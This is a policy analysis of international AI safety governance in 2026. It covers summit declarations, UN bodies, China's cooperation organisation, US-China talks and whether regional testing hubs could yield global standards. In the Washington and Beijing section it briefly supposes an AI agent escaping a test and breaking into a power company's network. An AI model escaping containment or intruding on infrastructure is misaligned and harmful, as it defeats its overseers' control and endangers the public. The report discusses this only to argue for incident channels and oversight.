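Developers also promise to disclose known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and build in ways to shut the models down. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders.

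The promise of access for outside evaluators could matter most. The institutes have used mainly downloadable models in their joint exercises, and this promise might help them reach models that companies keep private. But the developer still decides how much access to give. The shutdown promise also has a gap, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but not the copies other people have downloaded, and several signatories publish their models' weights.

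Stanciuc reports that the French group CeSIA considers the declaration toothless and says it sets no shared limits on risk. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. The criticism is fair, though less so in Europe, where the AI Act already makes some of the declaration's promises legal duties. Elsewhere, the public repository may put some pressure on companies, because a missing or late result would be easy to notice.

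### Macron's market condition

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Macron has since argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). ABC Color does not list this condition among the commitments, so the other signatories may not have accepted it.

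The proposal would be difficult to carry out as he described it. The EU sets trade rules for all its members, so France could not impose the condition alone, and the AI Act does not require developers to sign a declaration. A signature is also poor evidence of safety, because a company can sign without changing anything. A condition like the one in aviation would require a test result or an audit, and the Paris signatories have only just promised to develop a common way of producing these.

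Google and Meta would be the first test of the policy. Millions of Europeans use their services every day, so a government's threat to remove those services over an unsigned declaration would be hard to believe. The threat would be more credible if it applied only to a new model whose developer had refused an independent evaluation. Companies would then lose a future product rather than their existing business, and customers would keep the services they already used.

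### The Bridgetown call

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. At the end, Guterres asked governments to agree on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Reports of his request differ slightly. AllAfrica quotes him as asking states to "begin discussions", while Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, citing AFP, says he asked them to develop the framework within the next year. Starting talks within a year is realistic, but finishing them in that time would be very fast for the UN.

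The framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this work themselves. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres spoke in Bridgetown of comparable assessments and common terminology. He does not want identical laws everywhere, so national authorities would keep their own rules but produce results that others could understand. He also called for "credible" oversight, but the reports name no body that would provide it.

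Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* points out that the hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal with no firm promises of money. It was unclear which governments would formally support it, and the newspaper found no evidence of a commitment from the US or China. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He plans to urge his successor to make control of AI a priority, but the successor will have to decide whether to pursue a deadline set by someone else.

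The summit was more useful in showing what poorer countries want. According to Mediafax, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them have no team of their own. An international warning about a dangerous AI agent would do little good in a country where nobody could act on it.

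Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed that governments, companies and charities give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. A regional pool could also run evaluations, which would be cheaper than a separate computing centre for each small state. Guterres has also proposed a global fund for AI training and capacity. According to Berliner Zeitung, the fund's target is about $3 billion in initial pledges, several times the IAEA's regular annual budget, but the declaration names no donors.

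Asked whether her government should be able to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, Mottley said this should be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. A government can put both terms into its contracts without waiting for a treaty. But a large developer could decline to sell to Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people. Caribbean governments that bought AI services together would have more bargaining power.

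### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

A UN framework would build on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in a single resolution. Neither covers military uses of AI.

The panel's 40 members began three-year terms in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, which prevents American and Chinese researchers from dominating it. The United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against the appointments. The panel presented its first report in July, on the morning the Dialogue opened in Geneva. Its finding that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models is one of the main arguments for the help Guterres wants. But the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so it cannot decide which models are too dangerous to release.

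The Dialogue's task is to discuss international cooperation and share good practice, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. But it reaches governments that other meetings have missed. AllAfrica reports that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres told them that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility.

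The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, within the year that Guterres gave governments. The timing helps, but a short annual meeting of so many countries is poorly suited to drafting technical rules. Governments that want a framework by November 2027 would have to set up a separate negotiating group, probably early that year. The panel could advise the group on which risks to cover first, and the network of AI institutes could supply test methods.

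### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. The organisation will be independent of the UN, but the agreement refers to the principles of the UN Charter.

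Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and equitable" development of AI. China's foreign ministry has presented it mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI and reduce the gap between rich and poor countries. Of the five tasks listed at the start of this report, sharing benefits is the closest to these aims.

China Daily's account mentions no verification powers, such as inspections or required tests, and no penalties. The organisation could still take up safety work later, for example by helping members evaluate the Chinese open-weight models that many of them already use. It would have to publish its methods to reassure outsiders. An organisation headquartered in Shanghai will face doubts about its independence when it assesses Chinese companies, and American institutes face the same doubts in China.

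For a government with no AI developers of its own, the Chinese offer may be more attractive than the Western declarations. The Finnish-Norwegian call includes wider access to expertise but is mostly about controlling frontier models. A country whose schools and hospitals lack computing power has more immediate uses for training and cheap access. A state can join both efforts. The danger is that the two groups develop separate test methods, and a regulator in Brussels cannot rely on the results of tests done in Shanghai.

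### Washington and Beijing

The US government prefers voluntary arrangements with its own companies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

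The accord covers some important companies that the Paris Call does not, namely Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic eventually signed both. Both texts involve outsiders checking what a company does. If the American auditors published their findings in the format that the Paris signatories are developing, other governments could use the findings without the United States joining an international agreement. The Trump administration might accept this more readily than a treaty, but auditors whom the companies choose and pay would have the same conflict of interest as Common Criteria laboratories.

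China speaks much more favourably about international institutions than the United States does, and its government has long said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Its public statements put development and equal access first. But neither country has agreed to let foreigners inspect its developers. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan offered a historical explanation at the Asia Society in New York. He said that China missed the industrial revolution, went through more than a century of humiliation and has "absolutely no intention" of missing the next one. A government that sees AI this way will be suspicious of any limit that seems to preserve an American lead.

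On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The known results so far are the channel and the plan for more talks, with no common test or limit.

Even a channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. An early warning with technical details would help them stop the agent and give them a reason not to retaliate. This requires little trust, because both sides want to avoid an accidental conflict. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, likewise agreed that people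 and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although they set up no way to check compliance.

### What Amodei proposed

Some of the strongest calls for outside control have come from people who run AI companies. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. He and OpenAI's Sam Altman briefed the Security Council on 23 September.

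Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a company could see problems during training and testing, when the incidents of 2026 happened. Placing them there resembles the American practice of stationing inspectors at nuclear power plants, although a nuclear operator cannot ask its inspectors to leave.

The second step needs governments, because competing companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law and could lose customers to any company that ignores the agreement. Amodei's critics can point out that a slowdown would suit a company already near the front. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* lists Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among those who want to move ahead at full speed. They have commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips and Meta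 is trying to catch up.

### How likely is an inspectorate?

The HeadTopics article calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Renata Dwan and Gill write, in an article that Berliner Zeitung cites, that neither country supported earlier central safety initiatives. Their claim is a little too sweeping, because both governments signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. Both have been much more willing to endorse general principles than to accept obligations.

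The United States and the Soviet Union helped to build the IAEA during the Cold War, so rivalry alone does not rule out an international inspectorate for AI. But they built the IAEA mainly to inspect other countries, and an AI treaty that exempted the leading powers in the same way would leave out most frontier laboratories. An "IAEA for AI" would therefore need the two strongest states to accept a level of inspection that the IAEA never obtained from them. None of the 2026 proposals explains how to get them to accept it.

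A smaller institution has better prospects. It could collect incident reports, publish common test methods and call a meeting when a model showed dangerous new abilities. The Finnish-Norwegian call includes all of these tasks, and none requires a foreign inspector to enter an American or Chinese laboratory. The institution would depend on what companies and national institutes chose to tell it, so it could miss the most serious cases.

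The idea of a global AI institution may get its next serious hearing in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to put AI at the forefront of the G20 that year and has offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute. He has since asked the institute to work with industry on new international standards. The G20 includes both leading AI states, the United States and China, and two regional organisations, the EU and the African Union. It works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block a text.

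## What the cases share, and whether regional testing can produce global standards

The precedents and the current AI arrangements compare as follows:

| Case | What is checked, and by whom | Reason to join | Penalty for failing | Role of regional bodies | Years from first scheme to global arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material; IAEA inspectors | Fuel, reactors, reassurance about neighbours | Report to the Security Council; loss of supplies | Share the inspecting in two regions | 4 to found the agency (1953–57); about 17 to the model treaty agreement |
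| Euratom | Civilian nuclear material; European Commission inspectors | American uranium | Warning, outside administration, loss of material | Is the regional body | 15 to an agreement with the IAEA (1958–73) |
| ABACC | Nuclear material; Argentine and Brazilian inspectors | An end to mutual suspicion | Referral to the Security Council, through the IAEA | Is the regional body | Under 3 (1991–94) |
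| Common Criteria | Security of products; private laboratories under national bodies | One test for many markets | No certificate, fewer government sales | European governments merged their criteria first | 15 to mutual recognition (1983–98) |
| Aviation | Governments' safety oversight; ICAO auditors | International routes | Other countries block new routes | Pool inspectors for small states | Global from 1944; compulsory audits 54 years later |
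| Money laundering | Laws and their results; officials from other countries | Cheap, fast payments | Public listing | Evaluate most non-members | 21 to the present lists (1989–2010) |
| AI institutes' network | Mostly open-weight models; national institutes and the EU's AI Office | Shared methods, staff and languages | None | The EU is a member | No recognition of results after more than 2 |
| EU AI Act | Developers' safety work and documents; AI Office | Access to the EU market | Fines, orders, restricted sales | The EU makes the rules | No global arrangement |
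| Council of Europe AI convention | Governments' protection of rights; a conference of members | Mostly reputation | None | Open to other regions | Not yet in force |

The year counts are rough, because the cases have different starting points and reached different kinds of arrangement.

In the older cases, members gain something concrete by joining, such as reactor fuel or access to foreign customers. The organisation that checks compliance usually has little power to punish, and suppliers, banks and foreign regulators provide most of the pressure to comply.

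In the older cases, outsiders also check the bodies that inspect and certify. The IAEA remeasures part of what Euratom has measured, foreign experts watch a new Common Criteria certification body at work, and ICAO audits the regulators who supervise airlines. The AI institutes repeat some of one another's tests, but nobody yet has the job of deciding whether an institute is competent.

### Two directions of growth

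In computer security, separate schemes merged into a global standard. Four European governments combined their criteria, and their joint text became one of the sources for the Common Criteria. In aviation and financial crime, a central organisation wrote the rules and regional bodies now help to apply them. FATF's nine regional bodies are therefore not proof that AI hubs could build a global standard.

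Euratom's members influenced the terms of global nuclear inspection, and ABACC may have helped bring two reluctant countries into the system, but both regional bodies relied on the IAEA, which already existed.

Trade is another example of merging. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes how the 1947 tariff agreement and many regional, bilateral and sectoral treaties merged into the World Trade Organization (WTO). This took decades, and for many years governments mostly did nothing or used whichever forum suited them.

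The direction of influence between regional and global standards can also change within a single field. According to ENISA, certification bodies have been able to issue certificates under the EU's own cybersecurity scheme since February 2025, and laboratories carry out the assessments for it that the Common Criteria defines. The certification company atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that the EU's older national schemes could no longer issue new certificates from March 2026. Some of those national schemes had helped to create the global standard, and the EU scheme that has replaced them applies it.

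AI has no global standard for testing frontier models, so its regional hubs would have to help create one. This is harder than applying an existing standard, which mainly requires competence, because each hub would also have to persuade others to change their methods. Computer security is the only close precedent for hubs creating a standard this way.

### The regional route in five steps

The argument for starting with regional hubs runs like this:

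1. Hubs test AI systems and gain experience.
2. They compare their methods and find out why their results differ.
3. Regulators accept results from one another's hubs.
4. The shared methods become a common written standard.
5. Governments and other buyers require the standard in their markets.

Hubs would also reduce the number of relationships to manage. If 36 countries each made a separate agreement with every other, they would need 630 (36 × 35 ÷ 2), while six hubs would need 15. A single multilateral arrangement would avoid this problem, but its members would still have to review every laboratory, which is easier with six than with 36.

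Testing has begun, though mostly at national level. The Datasphere Initiative's *Launch Event Summary ICC* (2025) reports that researchers had mapped 66 sandbox initiatives but that cross-border collaboration was still at an early stage. The EU can order evaluations, and Singapore's programme attracts foreign companies, but few regions have a shared testing centre. The consultancy Technopolis Group says Latin America has no region-wide mechanism even for coordinating AI policy. It recommends a regional model for regulation and an observatory to collect evidence, but neither would test AI models.

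The AI institutes' network has reached the stage of comparing testing methods. Its joint exercises have helped explain much about why results differ, but have done less to make them agree. A model's hacking score still depended heavily on which benchmark was used.

No AI arrangement has reached mutual recognition of test results. Even inside the EU, completing a sandbox trial gives a company no legal presumption that its product complies with the AI Act (Ahern, 2025), so it may still have to demonstrate compliance another way.

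The history of the Common Criteria also suggests that standard-writing comes before recognition, the reverse of the order the argument assumes. According to NIST's bulletin of November 1998, the sponsors finished version 2.0 of the criteria in April 1998, and most of them signed a recognition agreement that October. Governments wanted to know what a foreign laboratory had tested before they promised to accept its results. The Netherlands had helped to write the criteria but did not sign until May 2000, according to NSA's *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations* (2000).

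One useful exception came in April 1996, when NIST advised American agencies that they could use basic products evaluated under the American, Canadian or European criteria where the threat was low. It admitted that full equivalence was hard to establish. AI regulators could likewise start by accepting foreign test results on low-risk matters while they work on a common method for the rest.

AI has committees that could write a standard, but so far only the beginnings of a text. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) counts 59 countries on the main international committee for AI standards, which had published 21 standards by early 2025. The institutes' guidance of July 2026 is the closest thing to a shared method for testing models, but it doesn't cover agents. In computer security, an international working group had existed since 1990 and adopted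 the sponsors' drafts as its own from 1994. The drafters also made the new assurance levels roughly match the old ones, so that earlier evaluations remained useful. AI hubs will find it easier to give up their own methods if they can keep using their old results.

The EU has reached the last step without completing the earlier ones. The Commission can restrict the sale of a model, but it has no internationally agreed test it could require a developer to pass.

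Separate regional tests may help produce a global standard. In computer security, separate national demands came before the common standard and gave companies a reason to want one. If Europe, South Korea and others each demand their own tests of the same model, AI developers may start asking for a common standard too.

### One evaluation on its way to a foreign regulator

Suppose a testing centre in Southeast Asia evaluates an American developer's new model. It tries 2,000 harmful requests in English and Malay and gets 30 unsafe answers, or 1.5%. The centre's limit is 2%, so the model passes. The centre sends its report to a European regulator, which would like to avoid repeating the tests.

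The developer could have prevented the report by refusing to give the centre access before release, or by allowing access only if the findings stayed secret. The centre may also keep its test questions secret, which would leave the regulator with a percentage score it couldn't examine.

Even if the regulator gets the full report, it could reject the report simply because no one it trusts has reviewed the centre's work.

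It could also decide that the test did not cover the model as it is used in Europe. European users will write in German and Polish, and the European product may give the model a web browser that the centre did not test. The developer may also have updated the model since the test, in which case the report describes a version no longer on sale.

The regulator might then run its own small check, trying 400 comparable requests and getting ten unsafe answers, or 2.5%. That is above the limit, but if the true rate were 1.5%, chance alone would produce ten or more about 8% of the time. The regulator could reject the centre's result or attribute the difference to chance, and either decision would be defensible unless the regulator and the centre had agreed beforehand on how to treat such a gap.

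They might also agree on the measurement but disagree about what result is acceptable. If Europe's limit were 1%, a model with a rate of 1.5% would fail in Europe and pass in the other region.

Finally, the law may prevent the regulator from relying on a foreign report, and its government may object on national security grounds. The Common Criteria arrangement handles legal conflicts sensibly. It lets a participant decline to recognise a certificate "in respect of that application only", so one refusal does not end the wider agreement.

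That makes nine points at which someone could refuse: access, secrecy, the centre's competence, the scope of the test, the model's version, the repeat test, the limit, the law and national security. If the evaluation had an independent 90% chance of getting past each one, it would get past all nine only 39% of the time (0.9^9). At 99% each, it would do so 91% of the time. A recognition agreement would therefore have to make refusal rare at almost every point. It could settle the centre's competence, the limit and the treatment of repeat tests in advance, but it would have much less influence over the developer's willingness to give access or a government's security concerns.

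### One institution or many

Researchers disagree about whether AI needs a central institution. Cihon and colleagues looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements and found good arguments on both sides.

A central institution can stop different bodies from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. No single authority was responsible for both problems, and governments took nearly 30 years to agree on a correction. A central institution is also easier to take part in, since a small country can send a delegation to one organisation but cannot follow a dozen.

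However, central institutions are slow to set up and hard to change. Companies need to lobby only one organisation to influence the rules, although powerful companies may also do well among many bodies because they can afford to attend every meeting. A central institution that fails publicly may discredit better proposals, and one that survives but does little may block them. Cihon and colleagues consider being stuck with a badly designed institution worse than fragmentation.

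Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement, for example, limited its binding obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval. An AI institution would probably face the same choice, since the countries with the most advanced developers have the most to lose from strict rules. Cihon and colleagues take no side and recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another or cooperate, and whether they fill the gaps between them.

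Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, call it premature to consolidate AI governance and prefer a "network of networks". They point to the G7, whose early work on AI led to the OECD's principles and later to the Hiroshima code of conduct, which spread well beyond the G7's members. Small groups of similar countries can act quickly, others can copy what works, and the failure of one body does not stop the rest. Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says donors do not influence its findings.

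Many other writers expect something like this network, whether or not they favour it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a growing expectation of overlapping institutions, and Hatz found that many researchers who study nuclear history would combine features of several organisations. A follow-up, Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, argues that rules can stay coherent without being identical if they connect well. For example, a company's report under the Hiroshima process could also help it meet the AI Act's transparency duties.

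Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, where a message can take another path if one is blocked. In AI governance, that flexibility would also be a weakness, because if one regulator rejected an unsafe model, its developer could turn to another that was willing to approve it.

Researchers call this forum shopping, and mutual recognition could make it worse. Suppose five hubs each have an 80% chance of noticing a dangerous fault in a model, and their mistakes are independent. If all five must approve the model, the fault gets through 0.03% of the time (0.2^5). If approval from any one hub opens every market and the developer can keep trying, the fault gets through 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). Real hubs would use similar tests and make similar mistakes, so the difference would be smaller. But hubs would still face pressure to lower their standards, because a strict hub would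 lose business to a lenient one.

Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that differing rules can lead to a race to the bottom, and one of their remedies is for AI institutes to recognise each other's work. This would help only if the institutes agreed on minimum standards first. They would also need to tell each other about failed tests, so that a developer could not take a rejected model elsewhere undetected.

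Forum shopping can also improve rules. When talks on landmines stalled, campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated a ban outside the usual forum. Cihon and colleagues add that powerful countries are usually better at this tactic. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, despite objections from poorer countries.

Incompatible methods may also become permanent. A hub that has spent years building test sets and training graders will not want to replace them, and companies will have designed their records to suit its methods. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warns that incompatible regulatory models increase uncertainty and erode trust, and it proposes a global roadmap to bring them together. China's new organisation adds to this risk.

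Whether regional testing can produce global standards probably depends on the task. Several independent centres are better than one for discovering new risks and improving tests, since they will make different mistakes and can learn from each other. Decisions about which models may enter a market need a common minimum standard, because otherwise the most lenient centre will in effect decide for everyone. Such a standard does not require a large central institution, but someone has to be able to suspend a centre that stops meeting it.

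### Can the regional route keep up?

International agreements generally take longer as more countries join. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38%. The Kyoto climate protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Agreement on new technologies is especially difficult when a few states have much more at stake than the others or when companies know more than governments, and both conditions apply to AI.

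The 15-year figure for computer security starts from the first American criteria. Work on an international standard began in 1990, and the countries with their own criteria started a joint project in June 1993. Most of them agreed to recognise one another's certificates in October 1998, five years and four months later. If the AI institutes took the same time from their Seoul statement of May 2024, they would reach mutual recognition in September 2029.

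That may still be too slow. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 350 over such a period. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train at the beginning would take about 3 × 10^23 at the end. Many more developers could then afford to train one, including some in countries that had not joined.

Some agreements took much less time. Argentina and Brazil went from a common accounting system to an agreement with the IAEA in 13 months, and the ozone negotiators went from a framework convention to the Montreal Protocol in two and a half years. But Argentina and Brazil could work with an existing global inspectorate, and the ozone negotiators agreed on what the problem was. The AI institutes are a fairly small group too, but they have no global body to join and no agreed definition of a safe model.

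Hubs could save time by agreeing first on what changes slowly. Methods for recording a test, reporting uncertainty, containing an agent and warning other centres of a failure will probably remain useful for many years. The institutes produced their first guidance on such matters in 26 months. The test questions will need replacing far more often, so the standard should specify who may replace them and how, without including the questions themselves.

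Even then, the regional route could not be the main protection against a dangerous ability that appears next year. National authorities would have to deal with that under their own laws, and the hubs could help by sharing what they knew.

### Parts of a blueprint

Supporters of regional action have said more about its benefits than about how it would lead to global rules. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* claims that blocs such as ASEAN are moving fast enough "to make rules stick", although ASEAN's AI guide is voluntary. In the Diplomatic Courier, Tomar argues that regional governance gives businesses larger and more predictable markets, but she does not describe a path to a global standard. ITU's *AI Governance Day* recommends regional sandboxes for jointly testing and refining AI frameworks, which covers only the early steps toward global rules.

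Some proposals cover separate parts of the route in more detail. Belfield would turn the network of AI institutes into an international agency, though most of the institutes are national. Trager and colleagues explain how market access could be used to enforce a standard, but the organisation they propose would write it centrally. The Future Society and Fudan University's AI governance centre both recommend mutual recognition. The idea of regional pools of chips came from the Bridgetown summit. The Common Criteria's rules for admitting and reviewing certification bodies could be adapted for AI with fairly few changes.

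None of them sets out the whole route. The biggest omissions are who would pay for hubs in poorer regions, how the hubs would get access to unreleased models, and who would decide when two competent hubs reached opposite conclusions. A plan would also have to specify what happens to a model that fails. If a hub in Nairobi found a serious fault in an American model, it could warn other countries, but no existing arrangement would require those countries to act.
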